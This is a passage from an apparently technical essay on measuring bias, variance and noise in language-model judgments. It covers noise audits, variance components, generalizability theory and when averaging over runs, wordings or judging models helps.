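A different way to split the error makes this pattern easier to see. In *A Unified Bias-Variance Decomposition and its Applications*, Domingos defines bias and variance for any measure of loss, including 0-1 loss, which is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one.

The definitions start from the "main prediction", the answer with the smallest average loss relative to all the answers given. Under squared error this is the mean. Under 0-1 loss it is the most frequent answer. Bias is the loss of the main prediction, so under 0-1 loss it is 0 if the usual answer is right and 1 if it is wrong. Variance is the share of answers that differ from the usual one. Domingos was studying programs retrained on different data, but repeated runs of one model can take their place. For a yes/no question, the result is

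error rate = variance, if the usual answer is right

error rate = 1 − variance, if the usual answer is wrong

At p = 0.8, the variance and the error rate are both 0.2. At p = 0.4, the usual answer is wrong, the variance is 0.4 and the error rate is 0.6. Every departure from the usual answer is then correct, so variance lowers the error rate, and a vote raises it by suppressing those departures.

When there are more than two options and a model's most common answer is wrong, departing from it helps only when the model gives the right answer instead. Suppose a model gives one wrong answer 50% of the time, the right answer 30% of the time and another wrong answer 20% of the time. The variance is 0.5, but it lowers the error rate by only 0.3, from 1 to 0.7. Domingos argues that variance is much more tolerable when errors are counted than when they are squared, which helps explain why some very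 unstable learning programs do well in practice.

The drawback is that the terms, averaged across cases, no longer add up to the error rate. If p is 0.8 for one claim and 0.4 for another, the average bias is 0.5 and the average variance is 0.3, yet the model is wrong 40% of the time, because variance raises the error on the first claim and lowers it on the second. The squared terms do add up to 0.4, since the average bias² and the average noise² are both 0.2.

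*Variance and Bias for General Loss Functions* notes that no definition of bias and variance is universally accepted for losses other than squared error, because researchers disagree about which properties the two terms should keep. For verdicts, the squared-error terms are better for dividing up an error rate, and Domingos's terms are better for predicting the effect of a vote.

### The share of error that is noise

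The choice of measure matters to a current dispute over whether larger models are less consistent. In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) ran fixed models repeatedly and calculated "error-incoherence", the share of error that comes from variance. This share rose as models reasoned for longer. On some hard tasks it was also higher for larger models, although they made fewer errors.

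In *An Investigation of Model Coherence*, Graham, Barsheshat and colleagues (2026) tested the measure on invented answers. A model that is right eight times out of nine scores 1.000, the maximum, while one that gives the same wrong answer eight times out of nine scores 0.125, even though it changes its answer just as often.

Hägele and colleagues used a logarithmic measure of error for their main results, but squared error has almost the same problem. For a yes/no verdict, noise² divided by the MSE is p(1 − p) / (1 − p), or p. The two invented models would score 0.89 and 0.11. So the similar patterns they found with a squared measure are a weak defence.

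Their score does show whether a model's mistakes are typical of it. But a model that is usually right makes only untypical mistakes, so a rising score may reflect better accuracy rather than more changes of answer. Graham and colleagues reanalysed answers from three families of models. On the 20% of questions that took the most reasoning, error-incoherence was higher for the largest model than for the smallest in two families, but four other measures, including how often two runs disagreed, were lower for the largest model in all three.

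### Judgments with no agreed true value

An essay grade, a decision to remove a post or a preference between two poems may have no right answer that everyone accepts. Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein write, in a passage Hai-Jew quotes, that the error equation "does not apply to evaluative judgments", since there is no error without a true value. They still regard noise in such judgments as undesirable and often measurable. They distinguish matters of judgment from matters of fact or taste because people expect "bounded disagreement" in them, and accept that how much disagreement is tolerable is itself a matter of judgment.

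Without a true value, only the three kinds of noise can be measured, as in any noise audit. A school can discover that one examiner grades a point lower than the others, or that a model's grade for an essay changes from run to run. But it can't learn from this whether the strict examiner or the others are right, or claim that more uniform grades would be more accurate. It can still argue that a student's grade shouldn't depend on who happened to read the essay.

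The same applies to moderation. If 60% of a platform's moderators would remove a post, noise² is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24, whether or not the post deserves removal. If 95% would remove it, noise² is about 0.05. An audit of mostly borderline posts will therefore show much more noise than an audit of mostly obvious ones, even with the same moderators.

*Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms* (Vasilyev, 2026) measured noise this way for chatbots. Five chatbot configurations scored 40 presidential actions twice a day for 30 days, rating each action's long-term effect on the United States from −5 to +5. Two runs of the same configuration on the same day differed by 0.27 to 0.55 points on average. Different configurations mostly differed by 0.67 to 0.88 points, and they gave the same action opposite signs in about 4% of comparisons.

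Vasilyev calls the judgments robust, which reasonably describes that spread. But a political leaning shared by all five configurations would not add to the spread. Such a leaning would also be hard to define as a bias because, as Vasilyev notes, it is unclear which group of people, if any, a model ought to agree with.

Disagreement can also reflect either error or a difference in taste. Suppose half the readers of a poem rate it 2 out of 10 and half rate it 8. If the ratings are imperfect measurements of the poem's merit, the disagreement is unwanted scatter and the average of 5 is a sensible estimate. If the readers simply have different tastes, nobody thinks the poem deserves a 5, and a fair summary would report both groups' ratings.

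*Using Large Language Models as Low-Cost Statistical Estimators for Human-Response Data* (2026) takes the second view and treats the spread in people's responses as real differences between them. The algebra is the same as in the error equation, but the spread is now part of what the model predicts. For the poem, the readers' variance is 9. A model that always answers 5 has an MSE of 9 against individual readers, and no other fixed answer does better.

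Repeated ratings can help distinguish between the two interpretations. If the readers who gave the poem a 2 give it a 2 again months later, they probably do dislike it. If they switch to 8, their first ratings were mostly occasion noise, which is hard to defend as a difference in values. But a stable difference isn't always legitimate, since an examiner might mark down untidy handwriting every time. How an organization uses the judgments also matters. A platform that has published one set of rules wants its moderators to apply them alike, even if they disagree about what the rules should be, while a survey of preferences would have nothing to measure if everybody had to agree.

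Runs of one model can disagree because of ambiguity or indifference, as Graham and colleagues point out, and not only because the model's values are confused. Lasting differences in values between judges can't be the cause, since every run comes from the same model. When a question has two reasonable meanings, the answer may depend on which one the model takes, and the remedy is to rewrite the question. A model with no preference still has to pick something if the format demands a choice. In one line of research, models had to choose which nation's citizens to save. When Khan and colleagues added a neutral option, GPT-4o chose it every time.

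### Free text

Pieces of text have no variance until someone chooses a rule for comparing or scoring them. "Drink plenty of water" and "Stay hydrated" differ in wording but give the same advice, so whether they count as different answers depends on which of these the rule compares. "Take this with food" and "Never take this with food" share most of their words but give opposite instructions. Which differences count as noise depends on what the user needs to stay the same. A company may want identical wording in a legal notice, whereas a patient needs only the same advice.

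When Nicholson repeated everyday requests at temperature zero, gpt-4o-mini gave several distinct texts per prompt on average. Across all the prompts, the outputs had an average vocabulary similarity of 0.89, where 1 means the same set of words. They look rather inconsistent by the number of distinct texts but quite consistent by vocabulary, and neither measure shows whether the meaning changed.

Graham and colleagues compared grouping answers by meaning with grouping them by whether they contradict each other. They asked 29 models 175 questions, 20 times each. To limit ambiguity and indifference, the questions were short and clear, and had either high stakes or an obviously desirable answer. The first method turned each answer into a list of numbers representing its meaning and grouped answers whose numbers were close. In the second, Claude Opus 4.8 read all 20 answers and separated only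 those that were incompatible. On the same answers, the first method found an average of 6.3 groups per question and the second found 1.5.

Most of the extra groups were presumably rephrasings or differences in emphasis. Under the contradiction rule, the 16 ordinary chat models gave the equivalent of about 1.06 positions per question. The rule still detected serious inconsistency. When asked 20 times to describe itself, GPT-4.1 always took the same position, but a version trained on insecure code gave five incompatible identities.

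The scorer also adds some noise. When Claude judged the same answers again in a different order, its verdict on whether they contained more than one position matched its earlier verdict 92% of the time. A study that scores each set only once would count some of the scorer's inconsistency as variation in the model under test.

Rigid scoring can make a model seem much more sensitive to wording than it is. In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) gave Gemma-2, a small open-weight model, multiple-choice science questions under 12 prompt templates. When they ignored the model's written answer and scored the option to which it assigned the highest probability, accuracy ranged from 25% to 90% across templates, with a standard deviation of 28 percentage points. When another language model compared the written answers with the key, the standard deviation was only 0.5 points.

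A human check by Hua and colleagues supports the view that the scoring method causes swings in total scores, but gives less support to that explanation for changes in single answers. On 50 harder, graduate-level questions, human annotators found that Gemma-2 was right under all 12 templates or wrong under all 12 on only 52% of the questions. On the other 48%, the template changed whether the answer was right, even when people did the scoring.

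## Measuring the components in a model and choosing what to average

A school that marks essays with a language model can run a noise audit of the model in an afternoon, because a model in a fresh context doesn't remember the essays it has already marked. In this section, a judge is one model with one wording of the prompt, and the school might use any of several models and wordings. The audit estimates how much of the scatter in the marks comes from the model, the wording and the run, which the school can use to decide what to average.

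### Setting up the audit

1. Collect cases like the ones the system will meet in use, including borderline ones.
2. List the models and wordings that somebody might really use.
3. Give every case to every model under every wording, so that the design is crossed.
4. Run each combination at least twice, each time in a fresh context.
5. Fit a random-effects model to the results and read off the variance components.

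With 50 essays, three models, four wordings and two runs, this takes 50 × 3 × 4 × 2 = 1,200 requests.

The wordings have to mean the same thing. Messing requires them to share the same task or rubric, content, answer format, amount of reasoning and scoring method.

To measure run-to-run variation, the model must generate a new answer to each repeated request. Anand (2026), in *Ask Which, Not How Good*, found that 99.8% of the repeated requests at first returned exact copies, because the service between the researcher and the models had stored the earlier answers and resent them. Anyone relying on these copies would conclude that the models had no run-to-run variation. Some reasoning models also returned empty answers when the limit on output length left room for only a score, and so dropped out of the panel unnoticed.

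A random-effects model treats the cases and wordings in the audit as samples from larger groups and estimates how much each group varies. This usually makes sense for the school, which wants to know about future essays and other reasonable wordings. Messing treats the language models as a fixed list, because people choose a model deliberately and rarely want to generalize to all models.

### Reading off the components

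To keep the formulas short, take a single model, with C essays, W wordings and R runs of each combination. Each mark is the overall average plus an essay effect, a wording effect, a wording-by-essay effect and a run effect. For each kind of effect, square its value for every mark, add up the squares and divide by the number of independent comparisons. This gives a mean square (MS), as in the table of federal judges. The components are then

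run variance = MS(run)

wording-by-essay variance = (MS(wording by essay) − MS(run)) / R

wording variance = (MS(wording) − MS(wording by essay)) / (C × R)

essay variance = (MS(essay) − MS(wording by essay)) / (W × R)

The subtractions correct for chance, as they did for the federal judges' level noise. If the two adjusters in the table of insurance claims were two wordings, the mean squares would be 32 for wording, 8 for wording by claim and 2 for runs. The formulas then give the corrected figures of (32 − 8) / 4 = 6 for level noise, (8 − 2) / 2 = 3 for pattern noise and 2 for occasion noise.

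An estimate can be negative by chance, and analysts then usually set it to zero. Messing uses restricted maximum likelihood, a fitting method that gives the same answers when the table is complete and no estimate is negative, and that also handles missing results.

If each combination is run only once, MS(run) can't be calculated. The remainder then combines the wording-by-essay variance with the run variance, just as the federal judges' remainder combined stable pattern noise with occasion noise. *Reliability*, a textbook chapter from Stanford AIMS Lab, likewise explains that when a model attempts each question once, a strength specific to one question can't be distinguished from a lucky guess.

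Whether this matters depends on what the school plans to average. Suppose the combined figure is 5. Averaging ten runs of one wording would reduce it to 0.5 if it is all run variance, but would leave it at 5 if it is all wording-by-essay variance. Averaging one run of each of ten different wordings would reduce it to 0.5 in either case, so the school wouldn't need to know the split.

### From one study to the next design

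Cronbach's generalizability theory separates the work into two steps. An estimation study (a "G-study") measures the components, as above. A design study (a "D-study") is only a calculation that uses those estimates to project the error of a design nobody has run yet.

For the average mark of one essay over W′ wordings with R′ runs of each, the projected noise is

noise² = wording variance / W′ + wording-by-essay variance / W′ + run variance / (W′ × R′)

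Suppose the audit finds a wording variance of 0.10, a wording-by-essay variance of 0.20 and a run variance of 0.30, for marks out of 10:

| Plan for each essay | Requests | Noise² from wording | Noise² from runs | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One wording, one run | 1 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.60 |
| One wording, ten runs | 10 | 0.30 | 0.03 | 0.33 |
| Two wordings, five runs each | 10 | 0.15 | 0.03 | 0.18 |
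| Ten wordings, one run each | 10 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.06 |

The last three plans use the same number of requests. Each new wording also requires a new run, so adding one averages out both kinds of noise, while repeating an old wording averages out only one. For a fixed number of requests, spreading them over more wordings is therefore never worse, provided the extra wordings mean the same thing. The estimation study still needs repeats to measure the components separately.

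The calculation changes if the school wants the average mark of 100 essays instead of the mark of one. The wording-by-essay and run effects differ from essay to essay, so they mostly cancel out, but the wording effect shifts every essay alike. One run of one wording gives

0.10 + 0.20 / 100 + 0.30 / 100 = 0.105

and ten runs of each essay would lower this only to 0.1023. Run-to-run variation is the largest component for the pupil and almost irrelevant to the class average.

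The same rule covers designs with several models. Each component is named after the things it depends on, and averaging divides it by the number of each of those things averaged over. For example, averaging over two models and three wordings divides a model-by-wording component by 6.

### Safety ratings, exam questions and human votes

The 141 answers in Messing's analysis of safety ratings come from AILuminate, a benchmark that tests whether a chatbot's answers cross safety lines on subjects such as self-harm and violent crime. Besides the wording, Messing varied the temperature and repeated the runs. The variance of the average rating divides up like this:

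| Source | Share |
|---|---|
| Judging model | 43.8% |
| Answer being judged (within a type of hazard) | 20.8% |
| Judging model by answer | 16.7% |
| Judging model by wording | 12.4% |
| Everything else | 6.3% |

The three components that involve the judging model make up 73%. Temperature contributes almost nothing, and repeated runs contribute less than 0.5%, though the figure for repeated runs applies only to the average over 141 answers. Messing notes that run-to-run variation is a large component for single answers, as in the example of the pupil and the class.

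The usual design has one judging model, one wording and one run. Messing projects that using three models and three wordings would lower the standard error (the typical chance error of the average) by 49% for nine times the cost. Using three models, five wordings and eight runs would cost 120 times as much and lower the standard error by only another 5%. For users who can't pay more, rating fewer answers with more judging models lowers the standard error by 9% on the same budget.

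These projections rest on three judging models, which give only two independent comparisons for the largest component. When Messing left out each judging model in turn, the combined share of the three judge components stayed between 68% and 83%. The result therefore doesn't depend on any single judging model, but a different set of models could give a very different figure.

The priorities were different for MMLU, the multiple-choice test. It has an answer key, so the components describe the models taking the test, not a model acting as judge. Differences between questions accounted for about 80% of the variance in the average score. The best plan was to use more questions first, and to add wordings only after using all 200 available questions. Asking each question three times under one wording made the estimate 1.6 to 2.4 times less accurate than this plan. At large budgets, adding wordings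 roughly halved the error that remained after every question had been used once.

Messing also checked whether averaging brings ratings closer to people's preferences. In Chatbot Arena, visitors see two chatbots' answers and vote for the better one. In 4,676 of these contests, ratings from one judging model with one wording agreed with the visitor's choice 67.0% of the time. Averages over three models and five wordings agreed 72.5% of the time. When the models picked a winner directly instead of rating each answer, averaging raised agreement only from 68.3% to 69.6%. Even perfect ratings would agree with visitors' choices well under 100% of the time, because one visitor's vote is a noisy judgment.

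### Uncertainty from the choice of cases

The 80% that comes from MMLU's questions isn't noise in Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein's sense. Some questions are harder than others, so a different set of 200 would have given a somewhat different score, but this doesn't cause any question to receive two different judgments. An essay that gets a 6 on one run and an 8 on the next does show noise. But if the school's trial happened to include unusually good essays, its estimate of the average mark would be too high even if every pupil received the right mark.

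Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, uses the word "noise" for both and divides the variance of a model's scores into two parts:

total variance = data variance + prediction variance

Prediction variance is the variance between a model's answers to the same question, averaged over the questions. Data variance is the variance of the model's expected score across questions. Averaging over runs reduces prediction variance but not data variance.

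Data variance matters even when models have no run-to-run variation. Suppose that model A gets 50 out of 100 true-or-false questions right and model B gets 52, and that both always repeat their answers. On another 100 questions of the same kind, each score could easily change by 5, so the test is only weak evidence that B is better. Someone who cares only about these 100 questions, such as a candidate for a driving test with published questions, can ignore data variance and note that B got two more right.

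Comparing two models on the same questions removes much of the data variance, because the same questions tend to be hard for similar models. Wang compared a very large number of pairs of models this way and found that prediction noise was usually larger than the remaining data noise. On MATH500, a set of mathematics problems, the standard error from the choice of questions was typically less than half the standard error from runs. When Wang compared two versions of a model during training on programming tasks, it was about a sixth. Averaging 36 answers per task would make the two errors equal and cut the total standard error to about a quarter.

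Ayyagari (2026), in *Pinned and Still Unstable*, reaches what looks like the opposite conclusion. Ayyagari uses "prompt" for the question put to a chatbot, which is part of the case here and not a wording of the judge's instructions. Ten models each answered the 500 questions of the Arena-Hard benchmark once. Four judging models then compared every answer with a fixed rival answer, ten times each at temperature zero. In the table below, the "flip rate" is the chance that two runs give different verdicts. The other columns count how many of the nine pairs of neighbours in the final ranking are too close to separate, given uncertainty from the choice of questions, from runs, or from both:

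| Judging model | Flip rate | Questions only | Runs only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.94% | 6 | 3 | 6 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.13% | 7 | 3 | 7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 5.16% | 5 | 4 | 6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.57% | 7 | 4 | 7 |

Even a perfectly repeatable judge would therefore fail to separate most neighbours in the ranking. Haiku almost never changed its verdict, but its ranking is no more precise than the other judges'.

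The noise² of a yes/no verdict is half the flip rate. If a judge says yes with probability p, the noise² is p(1 − p), and two runs disagree with probability 2p(1 − p). Gemini's noise² is therefore about 0.025 per verdict, if we ignore ties. All of this noise came from 12.5% of the comparisons, on which two runs disagreed about 40% of the time. On the rest, Gemini gave the same verdict all ten times.

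I think the two studies differ mainly in what they repeated. Wang had the models answer each question again, at settings that allow varied answers. Ayyagari kept the answers fixed and repeated only the judging, at temperature zero, which allows much less variation between runs.

In *Office Comprehension Benchmark*, Shaik, Gomes and colleagues (2026) had three chatbots each answer questions about office documents three times, and had a panel of three models grade each answer three times. The standard deviation of scores between answers was 1.6 to 3.1 times that between gradings of the same answer. A tester with a limited budget should therefore collect new answers before paying for more gradings, though a school can't collect new answers when each pupil has written only one essay.

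### What the percentages are percentages of

A component's share depends on everything else in the study, as the experiment with the plastic bottle showed for prompts. Żatuchin (2026), in *Query Language Sensitivity in Automated Sentiment Scores of LLM Responses*, gives a more dramatic example. Three AI services answered 15 questions about 20 brands in eight languages, which gave 12,933 answers. A separate program scored each answer as positive, negative or neutral. Żatuchin then repeated the analysis without the English answers:

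| Source | Variance, all languages | Share | Variance, no English | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Query language | 0.0110 | 26.49% | 0.0007 | 5.07% |
| Brand | 0.0006 | 1.46% | 0.0003 | 2.23% |
| Service | 0.0007 | 1.64% | 0.0001 | 0.60% |
| Question | 0.0004 | 1.06% | 0.0001 | 0.80% |
| Remainder | 0.0288 | 69.35% | 0.0132 | 91.30% |

Dropping any one of the other seven languages left the language share between 26.8% and 28.0%. The program had scored 36% of the English answers as negative, against less than 1% of the rest, so the quarter of the variance attributed to language came mostly from the difference between English and the other languages. Removing English cut the brand variance by almost half, but the brand's share rose because the total variance fell by a larger proportion. Reporting the variances alongside the percentages makes this visible.

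The cause of the English effect is also unclear. The answers may have been more critical in English, or the scoring program may have treated English differently. Its makers had trained it to score the sentiment of tweets in eight languages, and English was the only one of those eight in the study.

The remaining 69% includes interactions, such as brand-by-language effects, as well as run-to-run variation, because Żatuchin's statistical model has no interaction terms. An earlier version of the paper used its components to recommend how to divide a budget between repeats, questions, services and languages. Żatuchin has withdrawn that advice, partly because it extrapolated from only three repeated questions, which asked for different things.

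One badly chosen wording can have the same effect as one unusual language. Messing left a fifth wording out of the MMLU analysis because it didn't tell the models to answer with a letter, and many of their replies were cut off before they reached an answer. Counting those replies as wrong would have raised the share due to wording from 2.7% to 70%.

### What averaging removes

Averaging over runs reduces only run-to-run noise. Averaging over wordings also reduces the wording effect and its interactions, and averaging over models does the same for the model effect and its interactions. None of these reduces an error that all the models and wordings share. In the table of insurance claims, averaging endless runs of both wordings would remove the level noise (4), pattern noise (1) and occasion noise (1). The bias² (9) and the shared case error (1) would remain, so the mean squared error, originally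 16, could not fall below 10.

How many runs are enough depends on how close the case is. Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, had GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini choose the better of two answers 50 times for each of 29 tasks, at temperature 1. The answers were deliberately close in quality. On average, 13.6% of the runs went against the majority. Yagubyan then drew smaller samples from the 50 runs and recorded how often their majority matched the majority of all 50:

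| Tasks | Runs needed for a 90% match | Runs needed for a 95% match |
|---|---|---|
| All | 3 | 11 |
| Easy (under 10% of runs dissent) | 1 | 3 |
| Hard (10% or more dissent) | 15 | more than 50 |

The first row describes few tasks, since most are easier or harder than the average. A sensible plan is to run every case a few times, then add runs for those where the verdicts differ. The order of the two answers also changed at random between runs, so some of the disagreement reflects a bias toward the first or second position. With a fixed order, the verdicts might have settled in fewer runs, but perhaps on the wrong answer.

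The target in this table is the model's own majority, which may be wrong or peculiar to one wording. On ten of the tasks, Yagubyan tried a second template that asked for the same thing, with 20 runs each. The majority changed in 5 of 20 comparisons. Some of those changes may be leftover run-to-run noise, but others are probably effects of wording, which repeating a single template would not reveal. The two models' majorities over 50 runs agreed on only 22 of the 29 tasks.

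Repeated runs are especially unhelpful when a model makes the same mistakes each time. Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, ran the same model several times and took a majority vote on the better answer in each of 419 pairs designed to mislead a judge. Qwen3-1.7B, a small open-weight model, was right 46.3% of the time with one run, 47.5% with three and 48.2% with five.

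The errors of different runs had a correlation of 0.94 to 0.97 for the Qwen3 models. The runs are independent draws, but the model gets some pairs wrong nearly every time and others right nearly every time, so a mistake on one run predicts a mistake on the next. In the error equation, almost all of the error is bias and shared case error. With a correlation in that range, Qwen3-1.7B's noise² is only about 0.01, out of a mean squared error of 0.54, and averaging can remove no more than that, however many runs are used.

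For the MiniMax models in the same study, the correlation was 0.66 to 0.71, so repetition can remove more error. Yang and colleagues found that a standard formula, which assumes independent votes, was typically off by 8 or 9 percentage points in estimating the accuracy of these one-model juries. A formula that allows for the correlation was usually within 1 point.

Juries of different models also average out the model effects, but not the errors that models share. Yang and colleagues report that their mixed juries also did worse than they would have if the models' errors had been independent. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), no jury that took the median of several judges' verdicts clearly beat the best single judge on any test. A school that knows which model marks best may therefore do better to use that model alone. If it doesn't know, a mixed jury avoids the risk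 of relying only on the worst one.

More cases can't replace more judging models, just as they can't remove the effect of a single wording. Anand had nine models score the answers of 42 chatbot configurations from 0 to 5, in order to find out how well such scores separate the chatbots. A judging model that favours one chatbot's style does so on every question. With one judging model and unlimited questions, the share of variance in the chatbots' average scores that reflects real differences between them is

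real variance between chatbots / (real variance between chatbots + chatbot-by-judge variance)

"Real" here means only that the judging models as a group would agree on it. For the questions from MT-Bench, a benchmark of two-turn conversations, this ceiling was 0.60. It rose to 0.80 when Anand left out three judging models, including a deliberately weak one and an outdated one. The ceiling therefore depends on which judges one considers, just as Żatuchin's result depends on which languages one considers.

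Changing the task can reduce the number of judging models that need to be averaged. Anand estimated that bringing the share up to 0.8 on a matched set of MT-Bench questions would take 18 judging models with a general rubric, but only 3 with the benchmark's own instructions, 1-to-10 scale and reference answers. When the judging models compared two answers directly instead of scoring each one, the ceiling rose to 0.99, and a single judging model was enough. But direct comparison introduced a new error, because a chatbot won 8.6 percentage points more often when its answer came first. Repeating the comparison in the same order would not remove that advantage, but averaging the results from both orders balances it out.
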